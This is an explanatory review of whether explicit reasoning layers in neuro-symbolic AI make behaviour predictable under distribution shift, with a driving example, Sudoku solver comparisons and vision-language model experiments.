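# Whether explicit reasoning layers can guarantee predictable behaviour under distribution shift

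## What is an explicit reasoning layer, and what could it guarantee?

A neuro-symbolic system is an AI system that splits a decision between a neural network and a set of written rules. The network turns raw input, such as a camera image, into concepts, which are named, discrete properties of the input like "pedestrian present" or "this digit is 4". The rules derive the output from those concepts alone. The component that applies the rules is called the reasoning layer, or the inference layer in some papers. It is explicit in that a person can read it and change it without altering the network.

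Much of the interest in this design arises because neural networks learn from examples and can fail in unforeseen ways under distribution shift. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training and those of use. A traffic rule applies in snow as well as in sunshine, so people hope that a system that applies its rules explicitly will stay predictable when the weather or the city changes. How far that hope is justified depends on what changes and on what "predictable" means.

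### A car in two parts

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the design with a simplified driving task. The input x is an image from a dashboard camera. A neural network f, the concept extractor, maps the image to three yes-or-no concepts: green light, red light, pedestrian. The reasoning layer β takes those concepts, written together as c, and derives the action y from them with the help of a logical formula K, the system's prior knowledge:

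K = (pedestrian ∨ red light ⇔ stop)

The sign ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "exactly when", so the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go if there is neither. The whole system is the chain x → f → c → β → y.

A neural network rarely outputs a plain yes or no. In the worked example, the extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to the red light, 0.2 to the pedestrian and 0.1 to the green light. Probabilistic neuro-symbolic predictors, a common family of systems, compute the probability of each action by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to it under K. Only a scene with neither a red light nor a pedestrian leads to "go". If the concepts are independent, the probability of such a scene is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, which leaves 0.92 for "stop". The green light makes no difference because it does not occur in the rule.

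Developers usually train such a system only on images paired with the right action, since labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The word "pedestrian" in the rule therefore does not determine what makes the network output "pedestrian". A concept's grounding is this link between its name and whatever triggers it. A network can get every training example right with a wrong grounding, and researchers call this failure a reasoning shortcut.

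A network trained end to end maps the image straight to "stop" or "go", with no such middle stage, and may be just as accurate on familiar roads. Something in its weights may work like the traffic rule, but an engineer cannot point to it or edit it. To add an exception, the engineer has to collect examples of it and train the network again, whereas in the two-part system the engineer changes a line of K.

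A system can use rules without having a reasoning layer in this sense. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet require symbols with defined operations on them, and a coupling in which those operations constrain or check the learning or the output. A language model meets this definition if it writes a program or query that an explicit procedure then runs or checks, but not if it only writes out its reasoning in ordinary prose. The definition is slightly wider than the car example because it includes systems that use the rules only in training. For example, the "semantic loss" that Marconato and colleagues describe penalises a network during training for breaking K, but afterwards the network predicts without a reasoning layer between its concepts and its output.

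### Where the claim comes from

The idea dates from the field's early years, when *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) proposed the advice taker, a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce what to do from them. People could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it". McCarthy preferred this to the "nerve nets" of the time because an interesting change in behaviour that is small when described at a high level may take only one sentence to express in language, but has no simple counterpart in a nerve net.

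McCarthy's example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. Sixteen premises state, among other things, that the desk and the car are at home, that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, and that going somewhere puts one there. From these the program deduces that the man should walk to his car. McCarthy expected almost all of the premises to be in the program's memory already. The exceptions were the goal and the fact that the man is at his desk. A separate routine that answers the question "where am I" was to supply the man's location. The 1958 paper thus already separates perception from reasoning, but it deals almost entirely with reasoning and barely describes this routine.

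In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle restates the advantage McCarthy had in mind, that outsiders can scrutinise what the system knows and correct it by adding statements. Belle also quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, a critic of the symbolic tradition, who recalls that early vision programs worked in a "blocks world" of identically painted solids under fixed lighting and did not scale up to real scenes. So purely symbolic systems had trouble with changed conditions too, because they had difficulty translating the world into symbols. Belle proposes combining the two traditions. Logic can work with truth values or probabilities between 0 and 1, so it can use the graded output of a neural network.

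The most direct modern statement of the claim comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which launched a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) in June 2022. In its launch notice, DARPA (2022) said that learning from data lacks transparency and robustness, while symbolic systems "can be assured" but cope badly with real-world uncertainties. DARPA's *ANSR* page calls a system trustworthy if, among other things, it is "predictable with respect to some specification and models of fitness", and predicts that hybrid systems will "deliver robust inference, generalize to new situations, and provide evidence for assurance and trust". In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), which announced the research teams, the programme manager Alvaro Velasquez called integrating neural learning with symbolic reasoning the key to trust in autonomous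 systems.

Academic advocates make a similar case. Seventeen researchers wrote *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) after a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The paper places systems on four scales, one each for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurances scale runs from networks that need external checking to components that are "verified by design", with the requirements built into the architecture.

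There are three reasons for these statements. One is that new data can change a network's weights, but the rules in K stay the same until somebody edits them. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) draws this contrast for fields where the data keep shifting, in which "neural-only models must be constantly retrained to deliver accurate performance". DARPA adds that retraining is also the main way to repair a faulty network, and that it is not guaranteed to remove the fault. The reasoning layer has this stability, but the concept extractor is a neural network, so whatever makes networks sensitive to new data also affects it.

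Another reason to use an explicit reasoning layer is that people can inspect it. DARPA's full call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), points out that engineers have mature tools for specifying and verifying symbolic components, and have used them to harden safety-critical systems against cyber attacks. A user can also trace a single decision to its cause, such as a car stopping because it reported a red light.

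The last is reuse. A rule written for one city can be used in another, and a concept extractor trained for one task can supply concepts to another. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* says this helps transfer, since part of the knowledge is in symbolic structures rather than in the weights of one task's network. Marconato and colleagues list reuse and interpretability among the benefits of the design, but say both require the concepts to have the right grounding. For example, an explanation that cites a red light is of little use if the "red light" concept also activates for pedestrians.

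DARPA's call covers the difficulties more openly than its summary pages do. It acknowledges that hand-written rule sets are often incomplete in situations their designers did not anticipate, and cites Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that is still inadequate for many real-world tasks. One strand of the programme's eighteen-month opening phase was to demonstrate safe decisions about manoeuvres "while assuming perfect perception". The same document put the projected accuracy of the best object recognition from images and video, with a moderate amount of training data, at 60%, though that figure dates from 2022 and perception has improved since. The assumption is a reasonable way to divide up the research, since the second phase was meant to join the pieces, but such a demonstration can only test the reasoning half of the system.

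Splitting a system into neural networks and program code doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour by itself, either. Chiatti and colleagues observe that industry has built systems this way for a decade, with networks handling perception and ordinary code around them enforcing the business logic. They call such products implicitly neuro-symbolic, and find that assurances are the hardest of the four principles for these products to meet, because the code is informal and errors can pass from one module to the next.

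### What can change between training and use

"Distribution shift" covers very different events. The mildest-sounding is a change of appearance, such as snow covering the pedestrian's coat or the manufacturer fitting a new camera. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, 2026) studies this kind, usually called covariate shift. The inputs change but the correct rule from input to output stays the same, so K doesn't need editing.

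Familiar concepts may also turn up in new combinations. Suppose the training images show pedestrians crossing at red lights and empty crossings at green ones, but never a pedestrian crossing against a green light. K covers the new case, since a pedestrian means "stop" whatever the light. But the extractor may miss the pedestrian, because it may have learned to report pedestrians partly from the red light that always accompanied them. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (2026) compares three models on generalisation to new combinations, and reports that training a model to ground its symbols was necessary but not sufficient. The model trained jointly on grounding and multi-step reasoning did better than those trained on either alone. Grounding concepts and reasoning well with them therefore seem to be separate skills, at least when the system has to learn its reasoning instead of being given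 a fixed formula.

Distribution shift can also introduce new kinds of object, such as a horse on the road. The extractor in the example has three outputs and none of them is "horse", so it will report either a pedestrian or nothing, and K contains nothing about animals. Snow on a coat is a different problem, because the right concept exists and the network only has to detect it.

The rule can change while the streets look the same. Marconato and colleagues give their car a second task with an exception that lets it proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the street. The correct action for some images changes from "stop" to "go", so this is a distribution shift but not a covariate shift. The two-part design looks most attractive here, because the engineer can write the exception into K directly. But the new rule, unlike the old one, treats pedestrians and red lights differently, so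 the car must now tell them apart, which its training never required.

Finally, a system can cause a shift by its own actions, even when its surroundings stay the same. Developers often gather training images from cars with human drivers, but once the system drives, its own decisions determine which images come next. If it brakes a little late, the car stops with its nose over the crossing and the traffic light out of the camera's view. Careful human drivers will have recorded few scenes like that. A test on a fixed collection of photographs cannot reveal this shift, because the system's answer to one photograph doesn't affect the next.

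Real changes tend to mix these kinds. A car that moves to another country meets differently shaped lights, unfamiliar vehicles and a different traffic code all at once. A single figure for robustness therefore needs careful interpretation. DARPA set a target for ANSR of less than 5% loss of performance under "semantic variations", such as changes to the types of entities in a scene and to their movement. These examples involve new objects and new combinations, so a system could meet the target on them without showing how it would perform after a change of rule.

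### Four meanings of "predictable"

"Predictable" is used just as loosely, and an argument that a system is predictable in one sense can easily be mistaken for an argument that it is predictable in another. The term covers at least four properties that need separate treatment.

The weakest guarantee, which concerns only β, is that the same concepts always give the same output. A network with fixed weights also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, but nobody can test it on every possible image. A tester can check every combination of a few concepts. Three yes-or-no concepts allow eight combinations; under K, six of them lead to "stop" and two to "go", and a tester can read the whole table in a minute. The table doubles with every added concept, so thirty concepts give more than a billion rows, and the tester then needs the formal tools that DARPA has in mind. Even so,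 testers can study the layer's behaviour before the car is driven.

An output y is valid if it complies with the stated rules K, given the concepts c that the system reports. In symbols, the pair (c, y) satisfies K. An output can therefore be valid even when the reported concepts are wrong. Suppose the extractor misses a pedestrian in dark clothes at a green light. It reports a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, so the reasoning layer derives "go", which is a valid output. Marconato and colleagues are referring to validity when they write that the predictions of neuro-symbolic systems comply with prior knowledge, "possibly also with guarantees and out-of-distribution".

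Correctness means that the output is right for the actual situation, and it fails in the case of the dark clothes. It can also hold by luck. For example, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light stops, and stopping is right. Reliable correctness requires concepts that match the scene and rules that suit it. Chiatti and colleagues make the point about rules when they discuss networks with built-in physical laws, noting that the assurances depend on the assumed structure being correct, "as in neurosymbolic systems".

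Safety over a whole run depends on the sequence of decisions, so being right about each image does not guarantee it. Chiatti and colleagues phrase the requirement as "the system must never enter a state deemed unsafe". At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs almost 14 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view 10 metres ahead, "stop" is the correct action at every instant from then on, but the car still hits the pedestrian. The mistake was driving too fast beforehand, and K does not include speed. Ruling out such cases requires a model of how actions change the state of the world. A shield, which is a runtime component that blocks actions a formal model marks as unsafe, relies on such a model. The chance of at least one error also grows over a run. A system that decides correctly 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of making a thousand decisions without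 an error, if errors are independent, though many single errors will do no harm.

Whether a reasoning layer can guarantee predictable behaviour may depend on which of these properties is meant and on the kind of shift. The advocates' statements cover several of the properties. "Predictable with respect to some specification" is close to validity, while a system that can "generalize to new situations" has to be correct in them. DARPA's own terms are also in tension, because the agency ties predictability to a specification, yet Velasquez described trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task", meaning one for which nobody has written down all the rules.

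## What does a reasoning layer guarantee on an unfamiliar input?

A reasoning layer can guarantee validity even on untested inputs, because validity requires only that the reported concepts and the output fit K. Whether a particular system does so depends on whether it applies the rules in K to every prediction or uses them only to train the network. People may not notice the difference on familiar roads.

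### Rules applied to every prediction

Probabilistic neuro-symbolic predictors apply K every time. Marconato and colleagues write the probability of an action y for an image x as

p(y | x; K) = (1/Z) × Σ_c 1[(c, y) satisfies K] × p(c | x)

The sum runs over every concept vector c, which is a complete list of yes-or-no answers about the scene. The extractor supplies p(c | x), the probability of each vector given the image. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the vector and the action together satisfy K, and 0 otherwise. Z rescales the results so that the action probabilities add up to 1.

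In the driving example, the 0.92 for "stop" and the 0.08 for "go" are sums over eight concept vectors:

p(stop | x) = 0.648 + 0.162 + 0.072 + 0.018 + 0.018 + 0.002 = 0.92

p(go | x) = 0.072 + 0.008 = 0.08

The largest term is 0.648, for the vector with a red light, no pedestrian and no green light (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). Z is 1 here because K permits exactly one action for each vector.

The network influences only p(c | x). Snow or a new camera can change those probabilities in any direction, but the term in brackets stays the same, so a vector with a red light never adds anything to "go". The remaining 0.08 is there because the extractor gives red a probability slightly below 1. If it gave red a probability of 1, "go" would have a probability of exactly zero. Some outputs break the rules under every concept vector, such as a Sudoku grid with two 5s in one row. All their terms are zero, so the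 system cannot produce them on any input, however badly the network performs.

When the extractor is unsure, the chosen action can conflict with the most probable concept vector. Suppose the extractor gives 0.3 to the red light and 0.3 to the pedestrian. The chance that neither is present is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so "stop" wins with 0.51. But the most probable concept vector contains neither a red light nor a pedestrian, and reporting it alongside "stop" would violate K. The system therefore has to report a concept vector that fits the action it chose. With the same network and rule, a system that first picks the most probable vector and then applies K would go instead of stopping.

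### Rules used as a penalty, and cases in between

During training, the semantic loss adds the following penalty for an image with a known correct action y:

−log Σ_c 1[(c, y) satisfies K] × p(c | x)

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the same sum as before. If the correct action is "stop", the penalty for the extractor in the example is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. If the extractor had put only 0.08 of its probability on vectors that require "stop", the penalty would be about 2.5. Training pushes the penalty down along with the ordinary prediction error. After training, the system no longer computes the sum, which saves time and memory but allows the network to output a red light and "go" together. Marconato and colleagues point out that even a penalty of zero on the training data may not carry over to new inputs.

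Logic Tensor Networks give an intermediate guarantee. They turn K into a function that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a prediction satisfies the rules. After training, they take the most probable concept vector and choose the label that scores best with it. The output then satisfies K unless that concept vector violates K with every label. CCN+, a related design, removes this exception with a layer that forces all outputs to satisfy K. During training, abductive learning searches for the concept vector closest to the network's guess that would explain the correct label, and trains the network on that vector. After training, it uses K to derive the label from the concepts, so according to Marconato and colleagues it rules out invalid outputs, as probabilistic predictors do.

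A developer can also check the network's answers without changing the network. In *Position*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) propose releasing an answer only if a symbolic checker accepts it, and otherwise passing the problem to an exact solver. Every released answer then satisfies the constraints, however poor the network is. The scheme is most useful when solving is slow and checking is fast. It offers little benefit in Sudoku, their main example, where they report that the network needs about 10 milliseconds and the exact solver Tdoku needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles.

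### The Sudoku evidence

All these guarantees follow from how the systems are built, so they don't need experiments to establish them. Experiments can show what happens without these guarantees, and Kong and colleagues take their main evidence from Sudoku, in which the player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The solvers train on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits and are tested on puzzles with 17 to 34. Fewer given digits usually mean a harder search. This is a covariate shift because the puzzles change but the rules stay the same. The solvers receive the digits as symbols, so the shift doesn't involve perception.

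SATNet is a network layer structured as a logic problem whose clauses are numerical weights learned from examples. *SATNet* (2019) reports that, after training on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles, it solved 98.3% of 1,000 test puzzles, and just as many when the developers scrambled the layout of the boards. They took this as evidence that it had learned the rules. But *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (2024), which presents a competing solver called IRED, reports that SATNet solved only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer given digits. The learned clauses were evidently good enough only for the easier boards. A layer can therefore have the structure of a logic problem and still guarantee nothing if nobody has written or verified its clauses.

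AKOrN, a network of coupled oscillators that revises a candidate solution over many steps, does far better. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) reports that it solved every familiar puzzle. On the harder puzzles, extra steps raised its score from 17% to 52%. It reached 89.5% by making 4,096 attempts at each puzzle and keeping the one with the lowest "energy", an internal value that tends to be low for correct boards.

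Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural solver with under 1% violations on a preregistered test with a distribution shift would refute them. The solver must not use a symbolic solver or checker, and its architecture must not enforce the constraints. They describe AKOrN's remaining 10.5% error rate as a plateau that more computing cannot remove. But *C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that AKOrN solved 94.4% of boards with the same number of attempts when the attempt in which the network was most confident was kept. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.5% with a grid of small identical cells that communicate only with their neighbours, choosing the most confident of 2,048 runs. This appears to be the best published result on the test, and it leaves 1.5% of the boards wrong. Each puzzle has only one solution,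 so a wrong board always breaks a rule or alters a given digit, and the error rate is therefore also the violation rate.

| Solver | Source of the rules | 31–42 given digits | 17–34 given digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | learned | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| IRED | learned | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| AKOrN, lowest energy | learned | 100% | 89.5% |
| AKOrN, highest confidence | learned | not reported | 94.4% |
| Neural cellular automata | learned | not reported | 98.5% |

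The criterion may be closer to being met on other problems. Etcheverry and colleagues report 100.0% on mazes of 201×201 cells, much larger than those in training. However, their network stops information from passing through walls, which arguably builds part of the constraint into the architecture. Finding a path is also a much easier kind of problem than Sudoku.

A solver that got under 1% would refute the thesis as stated, but it would still not guarantee a correct answer on any particular board. Kong and colleagues themselves point out that an average over many boards does not tell the user whether the board in front of them is right, and this is a better argument than the threshold. They go too far, though, in claiming that extra attempts offer no way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, because energy and confidence clearly help to pick correct boards. Choosing by confidence helped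 less on mazes, where Kubo and colleagues found that their network was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

### What NeurASP's 100% means

Kong and colleagues compare these solvers with NeurASP. In *NeurASP*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) trained a network to read the digits in images of Sudoku boards and used an exact solver, which works from written rules, to solve them. After training on 25 images, the system read and solved every test board. Kong and colleagues say that it satisfies all the constraints "given perceived inputs", and their chart shows no violations for it under the shift.

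However, Yang and colleagues did not run the test with 17 to 34 given digits. They made their own board images with a puzzle generator. The absence of violations under the shift is therefore a deduction, though a sound one. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that a symbolic solver that knows the rules can provably solve the game perfectly, however many digits the puzzle starts with.

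The systems also faced different learning problems. SATNet and AKOrN received the digits and had to learn the rules, while NeurASP received the rules and had to learn to read the digits. Kong and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the mismatch is "the *mechanism of action*", because writing the rules down turns a reasoning task into a perception task. That is a fair reply to an engineer who knows the rules and wants a working system, but it is less convincing as evidence about distribution shift. Removing given digits makes the task harder for a network that has learned to solve puzzles, but it hardly affects a network that reads digits, since a 7 looks the same on an easy board and a hard one. The test therefore shifts only the part of the task that NeurASP handles with exact rules. A new font or a blurred image would affect the digit reading, which NeurASP has to learn.

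The choice of training puzzles also explains some of the collapse. The Recurrent Relational Network (RRN), another neural solver, scored only 28.6% on the harder puzzles after training on the easier ones. Yet *Recurrent Relational Networks* (2017) reports 96.6% for the same architecture on puzzles with just 17 given digits, after training on hard puzzles. Kong and colleagues write that RRN trained on 216,000 examples and still collapsed under the shift, but this combines two training runs. RRN

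 trained on the 216,000 examples in the run on hard puzzles, and it collapsed after the run on easy ones. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025), RRN solved 97.9% of the hard set after training on a broad random mix, against 98.9% after training on the hard set itself. Broad training therefore protects a neural solver fairly well against this shift, if its developers foresee which puzzles it will be given.

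A system can also learn the rules and still apply them exactly. In *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), a network infers the rules from solved puzzles and passes them to an exact solver. Every run with a suitable training objective solved all the hard test grids, but no run with an older objective did, so the reliability of exact search depends on the rules it receives. The guarantee is lost when the rules are given but a network has to apply them. *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) describes an experiment in which NeurASP supplied the Sudoku rules only during training, and the resulting network solved 66.5% of its test boards.

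An exact solver guarantees that any answer it returns is valid, but it may run out of time before it finds one. In *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026), a neural solver trained on 9×9 grids solved none of the 16×16 or 25×25 grids it was tested on, whereas the written rules an exact solver uses need only a new number in place of the 9. But the paper also notes that Z3, a general-purpose exact solver, solved only 42 of 100 puzzles in one collection, presumably because it ran out of time.

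### One misread digit

A small puzzle shows how much a guarantee "given perceived inputs" doesn't cover. Each digit from 1 to 4 must appear once in every row, column and 2×2 quarter. Dots mark empty cells.

```
Puzzle      Correct solution    Solution if the corner 1 is read as 3

1 . . 4     1 2 3 4             3 2 1 4
. . . 2     3 4 1 2             1 4 3 2
. 1 4 .     2 1 4 3             2 1 4 3
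. 3 . .     4 3 2 1             4 3 2 1
```

Suppose the network misreads the 1 in the top left corner as a 3. The solver receives a different puzzle, which happens to have exactly one solution, and returns it. The grid on the right breaks no rule and matches every digit the network output, but four of its sixteen cells are wrong. The solver cannot detect the error because it never receives the image.

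If the network reads the 1 as a 4, the top row contains two 4s and a simple check for duplicates catches the mistake. If it reads the 1 as a 2, there are no duplicates, and only an attempt to solve the puzzle reveals that it has no solution. The second cell of the top row must be a 2 or a 4, because its column already contains a 1 and a 3, but the row now contains both.

The puzzle has six given digits, and the network can mistake each for three others, which makes eighteen possible single misreadings. Eight of them produce a visible duplicate, and six make the puzzle unsolvable without producing a duplicate. The other four give a valid grid for the wrong puzzle. The network might also overlook a digit. Without the corner 1, the remaining digits allow both of the grids above, so a solver that looks for a second solution would detect that something is missing.

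A contradiction is therefore a useful warning. Kong and colleagues note that an exact solver can prove that a problem has no solution and list a minimal set of conflicting statements, whereas a neural solver would often return its best guess. In the example with the 2, the list would contain the corner digit, the 4 in its row, and the 1 and 3 in the second column. It would not show which of the four the network had misread, but a person could recheck those four cells.

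When a network's reading of a Sudoku board contradicts the rules, NeurASP searches for a probable reading that fits them. Yang and colleagues tested this with a network trained on only 15 images, which on its own read 15% of the boards without a mistake. Rejecting readings with duplicates raised this to 49%, and also requiring the board to have a solution raised it to 71%. The system solved the same 71% of boards correctly. On the other 29% it had the wrong digits, so any grid it returned was wrong even though it obeyed every rule of Sudoku.

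*Casper* (2026) takes the same idea further. It adds a layer that enforces the ban on duplicates in each row, column and box, after which a second network blanks out cells that look unreliable and an exact solver fills them in. The pipeline recovered from almost 95% of the digit reader's errors. Such errors add up quickly over a board. According to the SATNet paper, a perfect solver would get only about 75% of boards right if its digit reader were 99.2% accurate per digit. That limit applies to a solver that accepts every digit as read, and a system that rereads digits when they contradict each other can exceed it.

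Contradictions could also signal distribution shift without labelled data. If one board in a thousand was unsolvable last month and one in ten is unsolvable after a change of camera, the digit reader has probably become less accurate. This signal would miss some errors, as the four silent misreadings show, and how many it misses depends on how tightly the rules link the concepts.

Sudoku is close to ideal in this respect, and the driving rule is at the other extreme. K assigns a permitted action to each of the eight concept vectors, so no combination of errors can contradict it. If a developer added a rule that red and green lights never appear together, a reading with both would raise an alarm, though it could be a false alarm at a junction with separate signals for each lane.

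Developers also need to see when the extractor conflicts with K. In the formula for probabilistic predictors, Z is the share of the probability that falls on permitted concept vectors, so a conflict makes Z small. Suppose the extractor gives 0.99 to the red light, 0.99 to the green light and 0.01 to the pedestrian. Under the original K, the probability of "stop" is 0.99. With the added rule, Z is about 0.02, so the system discards 98% of the probability and rescales the rest, which gives "stop" a probability of only 0.503. This output is still valid, and unless the developers record Z, it looks like any other decision.

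## Do systems with a separate reasoning layer hold up better in experiments?

A valid answer can be wrong, and people who use a driving system or a digit reader mostly care whether it is right. To test whether a separate reasoning layer makes right answers more frequent when conditions change, researchers give a two-part system and an ordinary network the same altered inputs. They can then measure how much accuracy each system loses and how much it has left, which are easy to confuse. For example, a system that scores 50% on a yes-or-no question both before and after the change has lost no accuracy, but it does no better than guessing.

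### Three small tasks with known rules

Chen makes the most direct comparison, testing whether vision-language models can apply a stated rule to images that differ from their training images. These models take images and text as input and answer in text. In the addition task, the image shows two rows of handwritten digits and the system adds the two numbers. In the XOR task, it shows a row of 0s and 1s, and the answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. The shape task uses squares, triangles and circles in three colours, and the answer is "true" if all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

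The training images contain three objects, or two three-digit numbers in the addition task. The test images contain three, five or seven. A longer row makes the image busier and the calculation longer, but the rule stays the same, so this is a covariate shift.

Chen compares five ways of using the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The simplest is to state the rule in the prompt, add five worked examples and ask for the answer. Another is to fine-tune the model end to end, training it further on 10,000 three-object images paired with the right answers. In Prism, the model only describes the image, and a language model of the same size applies the rule to the description. In ViperGPT, the language model GPT-4o writes a short program that calls an object detector and the vision-language model to examine the image. In VLC, Chen's own method, the model lists the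 digits, or the shapes and colours, and a logic circuit compiled from the written rule derives the answer.

The table gives the task accuracies in per cent for three, five and seven objects.

| System | Addition | XOR | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with five examples | 27.0 / 7.0 / 1.9 | 71.7 / 49.5 / 50.1 | 65.1 / 62.1 / 66.6 |
| Fine-tuned end to end | 79.7 / 2.5 / 1.4 | 99.8 / 46.6 / 52.0 | 100.0 / 64.3 / 57.8 |
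| Prism | 50.2 / 46.2 / 30.7 | 51.1 / 50.2 / 50.5 | 58.3 / 55.1 / 56.4 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7 / 1.9 / 0.0 | 85.7 / 45.4 / 42.7 | 96.6 / 91.2 / 84.7 |
| VLC | 54.6 / 57.8 / 52.1 | 97.4 / 72.8 / 60.3 | 96.0 / 90.0 / 92.2 |
| VLC, fine-tuned extractor | 86.5 / 68.3 / 53.1 | 99.8 / 90.5 / 83.8 | 100.0 / 99.2 / 97.4 |

End-to-end fine-tuning beat basic VLC on all three tasks with three objects, but its average score fell much further under distribution shift, from 93.2% to 37.0%, compared with 82.7% to 68.2% for VLC. On XOR, the fine-tuned model fell from 99.8% to about 52%, which is roughly chance, while VLC fell from 97.4% to 60.3%.

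Memorisation can explain the collapse on XOR. Three binary digits have only eight arrangements, so a network can get them all right by memorising eight answers, but those answers are no use for the 128 arrangements of seven digits. VLC avoids this problem because its developer extends the general rule to seven digits by compiling a longer circuit, and the system only has to read the digits. It did not read them very well, though, and its score of 60.3% is just ten points better than guessing.

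The comparison is uneven in two ways. The end-to-end model was trained on 10,000 images, while basic VLC had five examples in its prompt. When Chen also fine-tuned VLC's extractor on the three-object images, VLC's average rose to 95.4% with three objects and 78.1% with seven. But this version was trained on a label for every digit and shape, whereas the end-to-end model was trained only on the final answers. A fairer comparison would include an end-to-end model trained with the same labels to write down the digits before answering. The study does not test one, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the exact rule and how much from the extra labels.

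### Why the other systems fell short

Prism also separates perception from reasoning, but its reasoning half is a language model. It scored about 50% on XOR even with three digits. Chen concludes that language models are unreliable for the reasoning step because nobody knows in advance which rules they can apply. That may be right, but the prompt told the model to reply only "True" or "False", without explanation, and language models usually do much better on problems with several steps when they can write the steps down. The experiment therefore measures what a fairly small model can do without writing out the steps. Adding 29 billion parameters to the language model raised its XOR score on five digits by only 2 points. Larger vision-language models, up to 32 billion parameters, also stayed at around 50% on that task when they had to answer directly, though they improved on addition and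 shapes.

ViperGPT, by contrast, failed on addition because its object detector could not pick out the digits. It scored 19.7% on three-digit addition and almost zero on seven-digit addition. Chen groups it with the systems that rely on black boxes for reasoning, but its reasoning layer worked correctly in these tests, since GPT-4o wrote correct programs for all three tasks and a Python interpreter ran them exactly. On the shape task, where the detector worked, ViperGPT beat basic VLC by about one point with three and five objects, a lead that could be due to chance on 3,000 test images.

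The form of the rule also made little difference. Chen replaced the XOR circuit with a few lines of Python and got nearly the same accuracy. ViperGPT lacked perception that suited the task.

A repeat of the experiment with a different vision-language model, InternVL3.5 with 8 billion parameters, supports this reading. With the same rules but this better extractor, VLC's average fell only from 93.7% to 88.0%, less than half the earlier loss.

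The repeat also weakens the case against end-to-end training. On the shape task with seven objects, the fine-tuned InternVL model scored 97.7%, against 98.0% for VLC, so a network can evidently learn that rule from small images and apply it to larger ones. It still failed on seven-digit XOR (53.6%) and seven-digit addition (13.5%). These results are consistent with Chen's conclusion that fine-tuning does not reliably teach the rule, but not with the stronger claim that it never does.

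In the repeat, ViperGPT got 25.9% on seven-digit XOR, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its errors were systematic. One possible cause is a detector that regularly missed exactly one 1, which always flips the answer. An exact rule cannot average out a consistent error in its inputs, and on a task like XOR it turns that error into a consistently wrong answer.

### When only the appearance changes

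Adding objects favours a reasoning layer because it makes the calculation longer. Changing the objects' colour or angle leaves the calculation as it was in training, so even a network that has only memorised the three-object cases may still answer correctly. In Chen's tests of such changes, turning all the digits red lowered the end-to-end model's score by less than one point on both addition and XOR. Rotating them by ten degrees reduced its addition score from 79.7% to 63.6%. Basic VLC fell from 54.6% to 39.4% on the same images, a similar drop that left it far behind the end-to-end model. VLC with the fine-tuned extractor scored highest after the rotation, at 72.5%, but it had also lost more than ten points.

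The difference is larger on the shape task. With colours absent from the training images, the end-to-end model dropped from almost 100% to 79.8%, while VLC with a fine-tuned extractor still scored 98.1%. With new shapes, the end-to-end model scored 72.9% and VLC scored 80.6%. The written rule holds for any shape, but the system can only apply it to shapes it recognises.

Chen's last test is closer to a real application. The system receives a dashcam image and outputs which of four actions (forward, stop, left or right) are safe. The rules come from ordinary traffic law and refer to 21 concepts, such as a green light or a stop sign. An answer counts as correct only if all four actions are right. For the shifted images, the correct answers are combinations of actions that the developers kept out of the training set.

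The end-to-end model lost a lot of accuracy on the shifted images. VLC with a fine-tuned extractor was the most accurate on both familiar and shifted images, but its extractor got all 21 concepts right in only 37% of the familiar images and 32% of the shifted ones. Prism's accuracy was the most stable but very low, at 15.6% on familiar images and 17.1% on shifted ones.

### Earlier tests on questions about pictures

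*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) had already compared the two designs in visual question answering, where a system answers questions about a picture. It used photographs instead of rows of digits. In its neuro-symbolic systems, a network turns each photograph into a scene graph, which lists the objects and their properties and relations. A language model then translates the question into a small program, and ordinary software runs the program on the scene graph. The systems tested are much older than current vision-language models, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to what is possible now, but the pattern of losses is still informative.

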